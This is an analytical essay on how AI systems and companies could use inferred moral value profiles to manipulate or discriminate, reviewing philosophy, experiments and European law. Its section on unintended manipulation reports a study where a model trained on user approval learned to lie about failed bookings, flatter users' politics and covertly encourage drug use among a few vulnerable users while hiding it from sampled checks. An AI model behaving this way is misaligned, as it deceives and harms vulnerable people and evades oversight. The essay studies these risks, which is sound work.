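Noggle (*Manipulative Actions*, 1996) points out that even people who would never steal or assault anyone often manipulate their friends and families. He defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the person's choice.

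The relevant ideals are the persuader's. On this view, a campaigner who frightens people about a danger he knows is trivial is manipulating them, but one who shares their exaggerated fear is not. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which both could be manipulating people.

Noggle's definition centers on the persuader's honesty, so it suits many uses of value profiles. If a campaign uses disgust to win over people who value purity, and its staff think disgust is irrelevant to the policy, they are manipulating those people even if every sentence is true. But the definition does not easily account for nagging and peer pressure, which need not involve false beliefs or misplaced feelings. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view about which feelings suit the situation.

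The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard for persuasion in a democracy. He rules out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or emotions the persuader doesn't share, which would exclude much moral reframing.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features of manipulation that researchers could measure in an AI system, and describe a problem with each.

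An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by diagramming causes and effects and checking whether a path from the system's actions to its reward passes through a person's mind. For example, a message may make someone anxious, and her anxiety may lead her to click, which increases the system's reward. But a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and it may also influence people in harmful ways without having one.

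Carroll and colleagues define intent without assuming that the system is conscious. By their definition, a system intends an action if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the action affects some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that ignored it would also include accidental harm.

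Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is unclear what they need to know for the influence not to be covert. The flat-hunter may know that she is talking to a chatbot but not that it has her profile, or she may know about the profile but not how the company trained the model.

Harm is difficult to establish because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If a chatbot makes someone more conservative, researchers need to estimate what her politics would have been without it and decide whether the change was bad for her. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that judgement, but it would also classify an AI maths tutor's attempts to improve a pupil's understanding as manipulation.

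The main weakness of this approach is that it has no rule for combining the four features. Carroll and colleagues do think covertness is probably necessary, so the open guilt trip is a problem for their account too.

### How the definitions apply

The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation:

| Case | Hidden influence | Interference with reason | Noggle's definition | The four features |
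|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaigner | No | No | No, if she believes her argument | No, because nothing is covert |
| Charity with bought profile | Only if it exploits a weakness | No, if the argument is sound | No, if the charity believes it | Unclear: partly covert, harm doubtful |
| Selective assistant | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if someone means to misdirect her | Probably, but intent is hard to show |
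| Chatbot with feigned values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it harms her |

The campaigner meets all four standards. Even Dowding's might allow her argument if she accepts that batteries make homes safer, though safety isn't her own motive. She has also told the woman what her motive is.

The charity is the hardest case. The woman knows that it wants her support but not why its letter is about power cuts. For Susser and colleagues, hiding the reason is manipulative only if the charity also exploits a weakness. Her concern for safety is one of the standards by which she is entitled to judge the subsidy, so a letter that appeals to it can be fair. But her high security score may also identify her as someone who panics about burglars, and a letter written to set off that panic would exploit a weakness and so be manipulative.

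The assistant's case shows that true statements can manipulate. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about real, recent crashes. Every adviser has to select facts, and an assistant that starts with the ones the user cares about may just be helpful. But this assistant manipulates the user by leaving out battery fires, which matter to her by her own standard of safety. It selects facts that favour the subsidy while appearing to select facts that suit her.

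The chatbot that feigns values deceives the user about why she should trust it. Some users would probably believe that it holds those values, since 35% of the participants in Yun and colleagues' study thought AI systems can have human values. The company could make the same argument for batteries without the pretence.

### Whether reframing respects people

The best defence of moral reframing is that it takes other people's values seriously. A campaigner who talks to the flat-hunter about power cuts offers her a reason she can assess by her own priorities, whereas one who talks only about climate change expects her to adopt his before she can agree. People often reframe arguments this way for friends. An atheist can even argue from scripture with a believer, provided he doesn't pretend to share her faith. These cases suggest that Dowding's rule is too strict, and that a persuader wrongs the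 listener by feigning a value.

The reply is that persuasion changes when the persuader's knowledge is hidden. A friend learned what she values from her, and she knows roughly what he wants. A charity that bought her moral profile knows which argument is likely to work on her, and she is unaware that it has this information.

Her ignorance can lead her to overrate the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all proposed policies would make her safer. Suppose also that campaigners usually come up with a convincing safety argument for 80% of the policies that would and 20% of those that wouldn't. When she hears a convincing argument, the chance that the policy would make her safer is

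0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose a language model with her profile can write a convincing safety argument for 95% of the policies that would make her safer and 90% of those that wouldn't. The chance is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

A listener can learn almost nothing from an argument tailored to her moral profile, but if she doesn't know about the tailoring, she will still give the argument the weight it would deserve if it weren't tailored. A campaigner who is open about the tailoring at least gives her a chance to allow for it.

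This reply has limits, because campaigns have always picked their best arguments and most people know it. Telling people about the tailoring may not help much either, because pop-up warnings in earlier experiments did not remove the advantage of personality-matched ads. The reply is strongest where a system can produce a fitting argument for almost anything.

Yun and colleagues see a similar danger in "weaponized empathy", when a chatbot sounds caring in order to steer people and extract information from them. They argue that this differs from the constant influence humans have on each other, because people have long practice at detecting human motives such as status, affection and money, and can read a face or sense that something is off. Users can't inspect the objectives a chatbot gets from its training, and the chatbot has no reputation or feelings to lose.

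Like a printed advert, a chatbot has no face to read, and the company behind it has a reputation and a familiar profit motive. But unlike an advert, a chatbot can spend a month asking someone about her day before it gives her advice. Once she has confided in it, she may judge that advice as she would a friend's, even if the company chose it for its own benefit.

### Appealing to values and changing them

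All four hard cases leave the woman's values unchanged. Her concern for safety still gives her a reason to reject a poor argument about it. A system that changes her values also changes the standard she would use to judge what it has done to her.

Changing someone's values isn't always manipulation. Parents, novels and philosophy classes do it, and a person can ask for help to become more patient. It is also hard to separate appealing to values from changing them. In experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, moral arguments made people see a practical issue more as a matter of right and wrong. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested whether chatbots can shift people's moral judgements more directly.

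Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to judge eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. It was instructed to act as a neutral coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four, it discussed a harmless topic, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the cases again.

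| Type of conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The main weakness is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Ratings would tend to move that way anyway, because of regression to the mean. A rating depends partly on mood and chance, so people who give an unusually high one tend to give a lower one next time. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected second rating is

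average + *r* × (first rating − average)

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. With an average of 6 and an *r* of 0.6, both chosen for illustration, ratings of 7.5 would fall to 6.9 and ratings of 3.2 would rise to 4.3 without any persuasion. Those figures are fairly close to what Teng and colleagues found after two weeks. Their neutral conversations don't reveal this drift in the table, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones partly cancel out.

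Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the ratings from the neutral conversations into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings that the chatbot tried to change did. This is reasonable evidence that regression to the mean didn't cause the immediate shift, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's steering caused it. Participants in the neutral conversations hadn't spent five minutes discussing the case, and thinking about it for longer might have been enough to moderate the views of those who had.

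The reply is weaker for the lasting effect. Over the following two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral conversations fell too, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed.

The study also doesn't show whether anyone's values changed. Someone may judge the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressure he was under, and still care about fairness as much as before. People found both kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they were unaware of the influence. But a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still find it convincing.

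Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning people to one of two GPT-4o chatbots, regardless of their starting views. One chatbot argued from moral rules, such as a duty not to harm (deontology), and the other argued for whichever outcome was best overall (utilitarianism).

In the first of two preregistered experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all alone once more. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome overall, so the two principles conflict. In the other half it wouldn't, so both principles reject it. Comparing the two halves gives a separate score for each inclination:

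outcome score = share of harmful acts rejected when the principles agree − share rejected when they conflict

rule score = share rejected when they conflict / (1 − outcome score)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts when the principles agree and 50% when they conflict has an outcome score of 0.4 and a rule score of about 0.83. Lyu and colleagues' averages, which are standardised so that 0 is roughly the overall mean, were as follows:

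| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no significant effect on the other. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on rules and 0.73 on outcomes. This is much better evidence of a lasting change than Teng and colleagues provide, although participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered their earlier conclusions.

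The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to politics. The researchers assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination towards rules, which reduced their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points. The policies included abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, so the shift wasn't simply to the left or right. Lyu and colleagues think people became warier of endorsing any new policy that might break a moral rule. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect.

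These policy figures are indirect effects, which estimate the part of the difference that runs through people's moral inclinations. The experiment can't prove that those inclinations caused the policy ratings. But the chatbots never discussed the policies, so if the effect is real, a company could influence users' politics through conversations about ethics that don't look political.

### Manipulation that nobody intends

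A company might train its chatbot to manipulate people without ever asking it to. Many developers train models on human approval, such as a thumbs-up after an answer. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that this gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means that works, including manipulation.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could happen. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded. It also learned to guess users' opinions from the wording of their political questions and agree strongly, however extreme those opinions were.

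The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations. Some simulated users, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage it, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

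Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model received no value scores and no instruction to profile anyone. It learned to identify vulnerable users because doing so earned approval. But another language model played the users, and the researchers had written hints of gullibility into the users' descriptions. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real people.

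Later evidence from real products concerns flattery more than targeting. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' well-being, argues that models trained on approval ratings learn to endorse users' beliefs when users only need emotional support. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering. The same kind of reward can lead a model to flatter everyone or to single out vulnerable users, though these are different behaviours.

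Whether to call this manipulation depends on what counts as intent. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intentional influence, and perhaps nobody at the company intended any. On Carroll and colleagues' looser definition, a model that systematically adapts its behaviour to win approval might qualify. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the service's purpose or foreseeable effects, much as the law treats negligence.

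The foreseeable-effects test is the most useful of these because it doesn't require anyone to settle what happens inside the model. Since Williams and colleagues' experiment, a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval can foresee that the chatbot may learn to exploit some users. If the chatbot also stores users' fears and hopes, it has more information to use than the hints in that experiment.

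## How inferred values could be used to treat people unequally

Someone who holds a person's value profile can harm her without persuading her of anything. An employer can reject her application, an advertising system can determine which campaigns reach her, and a chatbot can give her worse answers than it gives others. In experiments on hiring, advertising and chatbots, people's political views affected how they were treated. It is not known whether anyone already sorts people by inferred moral values.

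### Three kinds of unequal treatment

Direct discrimination on belief means treating someone worse because of their actual or perceived beliefs. A manager who rejects an applicant because he thinks she is Catholic discriminates directly, even if she is not.

Proxy discrimination means treating people worse because of a trait that stands in for a protected one. If a manager rejects every job applicant with a high inferred score for valuing purity, and devout people tend to score high, he will exclude many of them without asking about religion, and perhaps without realising it. Values can also stand in for ethnicity or for political beliefs, which equality law may or may not protect.

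Unequal service means accepting everyone as a customer but serving some of them worse. An AI assistant might refuse one user's questions more often than another's, or answer them less accurately. The user who gets worse service receives no formal rejection, so she would have to compare her answers with other people's to notice the difference.

### How a purity filter could exclude a religious group

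Suppose a fertility clinic wants staff who are comfortable with its treatments. It buys software that estimates applicants' moral scores from their browsing, and it rejects those with high purity scores. Of its 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to a devout religious group. All the figures are invented:

| | Devout group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Truly high on purity | 120 (60%) | 160 (20%) |
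| Rejected if the software is always right | 120 (60%) | 160 (20%) |
| Rejected if it is right 60% of the time | 104 (52%) | 352 (44%) |
| Rejected by mistake in that case | 32 | 256 |

With perfect software, the clinic rejects devout applicants at three times the rate of other applicants, although religion appears nowhere in its rules. Software that is right 60% of the time is more realistic, since the best results from browsing data were only slightly better. The gap between the groups is then narrower, but 288 of the 456 people the clinic rejects don't have high purity scores.

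The last two rows assume that mistakes are equally common in both groups, which is probably too generous. Software that relies on signs such as the Bible app in Kalimeri and colleagues' data will misjudge devout people who don't care much about purity, and at the extreme it would detect only religion. It could therefore reject even more of the group than perfect software would.

### Employers and applicants' politics

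Hiring experiments have tested for direct discrimination based on political views that applicants stated openly. In *Political discrimination in hiring*, Sinclair and Granberg (2026) sent 11,461 fictitious applications to Swedish employers after the 2022 election. Listing a political affiliation cut the chance of a positive reply by about 2 percentage points. Applicants from both the left and right blocs faced this penalty, though on the right it came from affiliation with the populist Sweden Democrats. Some employers may therefore have disliked any sign of political activity. The penalty appeared in cities but not in rural areas, and Arab men did better when they disclosed an affiliation.

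In the United States, the applicant's party seems to matter more. Gift and Gift (2015) sent applications that hinted at the applicant's party to employers in one very liberal and one very conservative area. In the liberal county, according to the Polarization Research Lab, Democrats had to send an average of 9.9 applications to get one callback and Republicans 13, which are callback rates of about 10% and 8%.

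Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024), in *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*, investigated why this happens. They asked 1,088 Democrats and Republicans to state the most they would pay workers to transcribe shopping receipts and do related tasks. Each worker's profile listed gender, race, age, education and party, and the participants earned more if they hired a productive worker. Participants offered supporters of the other party 7.5% less than supporters of their own, a penalty almost 80% as large as the premium they offered for a college degree.

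Half of the participants knew that the worker would really receive the wage, and this made little difference to their offers, so they don't seem to have been trying to punish their opponents. But they believed that the other party's supporters were about 7 percentage points less productive, and those who believed in a larger gap imposed a larger penalty. In fact, the two parties' workers showed no statistically significant difference in productivity. Dislike of the other party also predicted the penalty, even after the researchers accounted for these beliefs.

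An employer who correctly infers an applicant's values can still draw the wrong conclusion about her work. A profile could also give employers information they would otherwise lack. Among Abel and colleagues' participants with real hiring experience, 52% were at least somewhat confident that they knew job applicants' politics, so many were not. *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* (Acquisti and Fong, 2016) found that employers look candidates up online. That didn't always lead to discrimination, since gay and straight candidates received callbacks at similar rates. But software that infers values could reveal something even about candidates who keep their opinions off social media.

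Employers who leave screening to a language model could learn little about a new model's biases from testing the one it replaced. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used pairs of CVs that were identical except for the candidate's name, and found racial bias that reversed direction between generations of models. The experiment concerned race, but a similar one could test whether models favour applicants whose CVs suggest particular values.

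### Who sees which political ads

Advertising systems can treat people differently even when the advertiser doesn't ask them to. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $13,000 on Facebook ads to find out who would see them. They gave ads from Democratic and Republican campaigns the same target audience and budget. Registered Democrats made up over 65% of viewers for the Democratic ads, under 40% for the Republican ads, and 47% for neutral ads.

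Reaching people with opposing political views also cost more. Showing conservatives an ad for Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate, cost $15.39 per thousand views, compared with $10.98 for an ad for Donald Trump.

Ali and colleagues ran ads that looked neutral to users but appeared to Facebook's system to lead to a candidate's website. The skew remained, so the system must have been relying at least partly on predictions of who would find an ad relevant, rather than only on users' reactions. The researchers warn that a wrong prediction could confine someone to one side's ads without her knowledge. However, they could measure only their own ads, and the skew disappeared when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns.

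Later audits examined real campaigns. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that ads in Germany's 2021 election reached different audiences from those the parties had targeted. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European elections, focusing on those not targeted by gender. The gap between the male and female shares of viewers was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties' ads than for other parties' ads, so an audience that would otherwise be 54% male would be about 57% male.

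The European audit accounted for the ads' content, timing and age targeting, but it was observational, so something else about populist ads might explain the gap. It also studied gender rather than values. Missing a few ads is a small loss for a voter compared with losing a job, but a campaign may find it too expensive to reach people whom the system has assigned to rival campaigns.

### Chatbots that answer some people differently

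Early tests found that chatbots were more willing to help users with requests that fitted their politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with short biographies of invented users, followed by requests that the model sometimes refused. It refused requests with a conservative slant 44% of the time for conservatives and 76% for liberals. It refused requests with a liberal slant 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals.

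The model also seemed to infer users' politics from other details, such as which American football team they supported. It tended to treat fans of a team more like conservatives if the team's real fans leaned Republican (a correlation of 0.42).

A user's background can also affect the quality of answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three models were less accurate on a test of common misconceptions when an invented biography described the user as having little education or being a non-native English speaker. One of the models, Claude Opus, refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users who fitted both descriptions, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. All the models in these two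 studies are long out of date.

The best test of more recent systems comes from Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. He ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, a scripted user revealed an opinion over seven messages, asked a question on the same topic, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows how the systems responded on abortion. Positions run from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the last column gives the lowest and highest averages among groups of users with different views:

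| System | Answers that took no position | Average position when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Every system that took positions moved towards the user's view, though for most of them this result is based on a minority of answers. Claude also took positions more often with strongly conservative users (35% of its answers) than with any other group (5% or fewer).

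These results show different but not clearly worse treatment. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it sets out both sides without choosing one, and many people would prefer such an answer to a chatbot's opinion on abortion.

Climate change is a clearer case, because some answers are more accurate than others. Four systems gave sceptics almost the same answers as everyone else. Gemma took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves but 6.8 for strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Those users got worse information because of the views they had expressed. However, all six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

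Timoneda also tested whether a user's views on one subject affected a system's answers on another. After the conversations about abortion, the user asked about access to guns, which hadn't come up before. This was the experiment's closest test of whether systems treat users differently based on an inferred profile. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. But when asked, all six systems could correctly place users on a scale from conservative to liberal, so the other five could have used this information.

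An audit can go out of date quickly. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI, Grok's developer, intended the change.

Other tests have found less evidence of unequal treatment. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that 25 models gave to different invented users on 15 topics. The answers were largely similar, with an average score of 0.86 out of 1, but this measure could miss a single wrong fact in an otherwise similar answer. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found no group that models clearly favoured, and the differences between groups depended on how the user's identity was conveyed. Results from a one-line biography may therefore not apply to someone whose background emerges gradually in conversation.

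A chatbot can also save a user's views to its memory. In an experiment for *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT saved a note that the user was pro-life, but only after five prompts.

### Governments that judge people's views

The United States screens visa applicants' social media. Applicants for many types of visa must make their accounts public, according to *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026). In August 2026, a news outlet reported that the screening would expand to foreign journalists, but the State Department declined to confirm the details. The department later announced the expansion, effective 1 October, according to *U.S. Tightens Social Media Checks for Visa Applicants* (Morales, 2026).

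Courts have also ruled on government actions against people whose opinions it disliked. In September 2025, a federal judge found that the Trump administration had unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over protests against the war in Gaza. GBH's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025) reports that government witnesses had testified that no ideological deportation policy existed. In January 2026, the court ordered the government to stop arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen members of two academic associations for pro-Palestinian advocacy, according to *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* from the AAUP, a professors' association and one of the plaintiffs. The government appealed, and in March 2026 the case was awaiting oral argument. In August, the court in *Stanford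 Daily v. Rubio* (2026) held that the legal provisions the government used to cancel students' visas over such speech were unconstitutional.

The role of AI is more disputed. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that a surveillance programme called "Catch and Revoke" used AI to flag speech critical of Israel. A group of labour unions alleged AI monitoring in a separate lawsuit. A finding that officials punished people for their opinions doesn't establish that the officials used AI to select those people.

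These cases concern opinions that people expressed openly, so they are examples of direct discrimination. Lee and colleagues' models could often predict someone's party from posts about other subjects, and a government could use the same method to also flag people who had never posted about politics. Existing technology makes this possible, but the courts did not find that it had happened.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

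The 288 applicants whom the fertility clinic rejects by mistake receive ordinary rejections. They don't know that a score exists, so they can't point out that theirs is wrong. If several clinics buy scores from the same company, the same mistake could keep someone from being hired at any of them.

The clinic is unlikely to discover the mistake either. A campaign that misjudges voters may notice that its message isn't working, but an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. It has performance records only for the people it hired, and if they do well, the filter will appear to work.

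### Saying less for fear of being profiled

People who fear being profiled may also keep quiet, which is a harm even if nobody uses their profile. According to Higher Ed Dive, the judge in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* wrote that the State Department had left noncitizens to guess what conduct could get them deported, and that they censored themselves as a result. The unions claim that government monitoring has chilled the online speech of thousands of their members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders' Online Speech* (2025).

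But these people feared action by immigration officials. Someone who worries only about targeted ads has much less reason to stay silent. Most of Yun and colleagues' participants worried about value profiles, but that doesn't show they would confide less in a chatbot. A better test would tell randomly chosen users that a chatbot was profiling their values, then compare how much they and the other users disclosed.

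If people with unpopular views do say less, systems will have less evidence about them as individuals and may rely more on group stereotypes. Errors would then be more likely for the people who have the most to fear from them.

### Whether profiles or decisions cause the harm

One could argue that governments should ban unfair decisions without restricting profiles, since nobody loses a job because of a profile unless someone acts on it. Employers discriminated long before software could estimate values, and the Swedish employers in Sinclair and Granberg's experiment did so on the basis of a line on a CV. Some sensitive data also helps prevent discrimination, since the clinic can't check whether its filter excludes a religious group unless it knows which applicants belong to that group.

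A ban on unfair decisions works only if someone can detect them. An applicant who left her religion off her CV has no reason to suspect that it played any part in her rejection, even if the employer inferred it from a profile of her values. Limits on who can create or buy such profiles would protect her without her having to detect or prove discrimination.

Such limits would be less effective for chatbots, because a chatbot can guess a user's views and adjust its answer in the same reply, without storing a score that anyone could ban or delete. To detect this, regulators would have to compare the answers that different users receive, as Timoneda did with scripted conversations.

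## How the law treats inferred moral values

European law already restricts many of the uses of value profiles that people fear. How strictly it does so often depends on whether a person's score on a value such as security or purity counts as revealing a belief, which is still unsettled. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its state laws do little to limit the use of value profiles to persuade people.

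### Estimates as personal data

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as her preferences, interests or behaviour. A chatbot company that estimates the flat-hunter's Schwartz scores from her messages is profiling her. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, an inference about an identifiable person is personal data even if she supplied none of the information behind it. If the chatbot also scored her mother, whom she had described, the mother would have rights over that score.

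The company therefore needs a legal ground for making the estimate, and must give her a copy if she asks. She has no right to the general statistics behind it. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, Austria's highest administrative court ruled that a probability statement about a person is personal data, but the statistical inputs to a credit score are not. By the same logic, the flat-hunter could see her security score but couldn't demand the finding that people who ask about fixed-rate mortgages tend to value security.

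Correcting the score is harder than seeing it. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but under *Nowak*, a 2017 EU Court of Justice ruling about an exam candidate's script, this right covers errors in the record of an assessment, not the assessment itself. She could object that the company had mixed up her messages with her neighbour's, but it would be harder to object that it had read too much into her own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes that the GDPR doesn't specify how anyone could show that an inference is inaccurate. Her own answers to the 57 questions would be the obvious evidence, though a company could reply that a quarter of Yun and colleagues' participants preferred the model's version of their values to their own.

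### Whether a value score reveals a belief

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Special category data include data revealing political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, but Article 9 doesn't list moral values or behavioural profiles. *PrivacySkills* (2026) found that the privacy laws of California, Brazil and China don't list behavioural profiles as sensitive data either. A profile can still qualify as special category data if it reveals something that Article 9 does list.

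The EU Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials' declarations, including their partners' names, to be published online. The court ruled that a partner's name can disclose an official's sexual orientation, so publishing it falls under Article 9. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* quotes the judgment as saying that the article covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

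Case C-252/21 (2023) concerned Facebook's tracking of people's visits to other websites. The court held that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers all of it. An entire chat history could therefore fall under Article 9 if the user mentions her church once.

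The court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), where it treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a shop that sells halal food or a prominent politician's books.

The closest case to a value profile comes from Austria, where the postal company, Österreichische Post, used statistics to assign people probable preferences for political parties. According to BDK Advokati's *Austria*, the company argued that these figures were averages that didn't describe any specific person or reveal their opinion. The courts rejected this argument. OBLIN Attorneys at Law's *Preliminary questions referred to ECJ* reports that in 2021 the Austrian Supreme Court held that such an estimate is special category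 data even if it comes from anonymised polls.

An estimate of a person's concern for purity is less directly about politics or religion, because it doesn't identify a party or faith. The main argument for extending Article 9 to such estimates is that their link to politics and religion is well documented and easy to exploit. A campaign seeking devout voters could ask for people with high purity scores, and could easily evade the rules on religious data if they didn't cover that request. Another argument is that ranking loyalty above fairness is a view about right and wrong, and therefore a philosophical belief in the ordinary sense.

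The main counterargument is that a purity score is too weakly linked to religion, whereas a partner's name usually reveals an official's sexual orientation. In the invented example of the fertility clinic, 20% of all applicants belonged to a devout group, compared with 43% of those who really scored high on purity. An accurate high score therefore more than doubles the probability that an applicant is devout but leaves it below half. Among the applicants whom the less accurate software rejected, only 23% were devout.

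If such weak evidence can make data sensitive, almost all data are sensitive. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes a common belief that AI can infer anything about a person from any other data, such as their religion from their electricity use. If that were true, it notes, laws that separate sensitive from ordinary data would be seriously undermined. For example, a grocer would need explicit consent to keep a list of orders.

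British equality law offers a test of what counts as a philosophical belief. Tim Nicholson, the head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, lost his job and claimed that the reason was his belief in man-made climate change. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that the law could protect such a belief. It set five conditions:

- The person genuinely holds the belief.
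- It is a belief, and not merely an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

The flat-hunter's concern for safety would probably fail this test because, although genuine and important to her, it is a priority among her goals and makes no particular claim about how people should live. A high purity score would probably fail too, since it could reflect religious conviction, disgust at dirt or both. More specific convictions can pass. In *Casamitjana* (2020), an employment tribunal ruled that ethical veganism, the belief that it is wrong to exploit animals, is a protected belief.

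Courts use the *Grainger* test to decide whom equality law protects, but they don't have to use it when they apply the GDPR. A belief that passes the test therefore won't necessarily fall under Article 9. Article 9 also covers data that reveal a belief. A score for concern about animals, for example, isn't itself a philosophical belief, but it might help a company identify ethical vegans.

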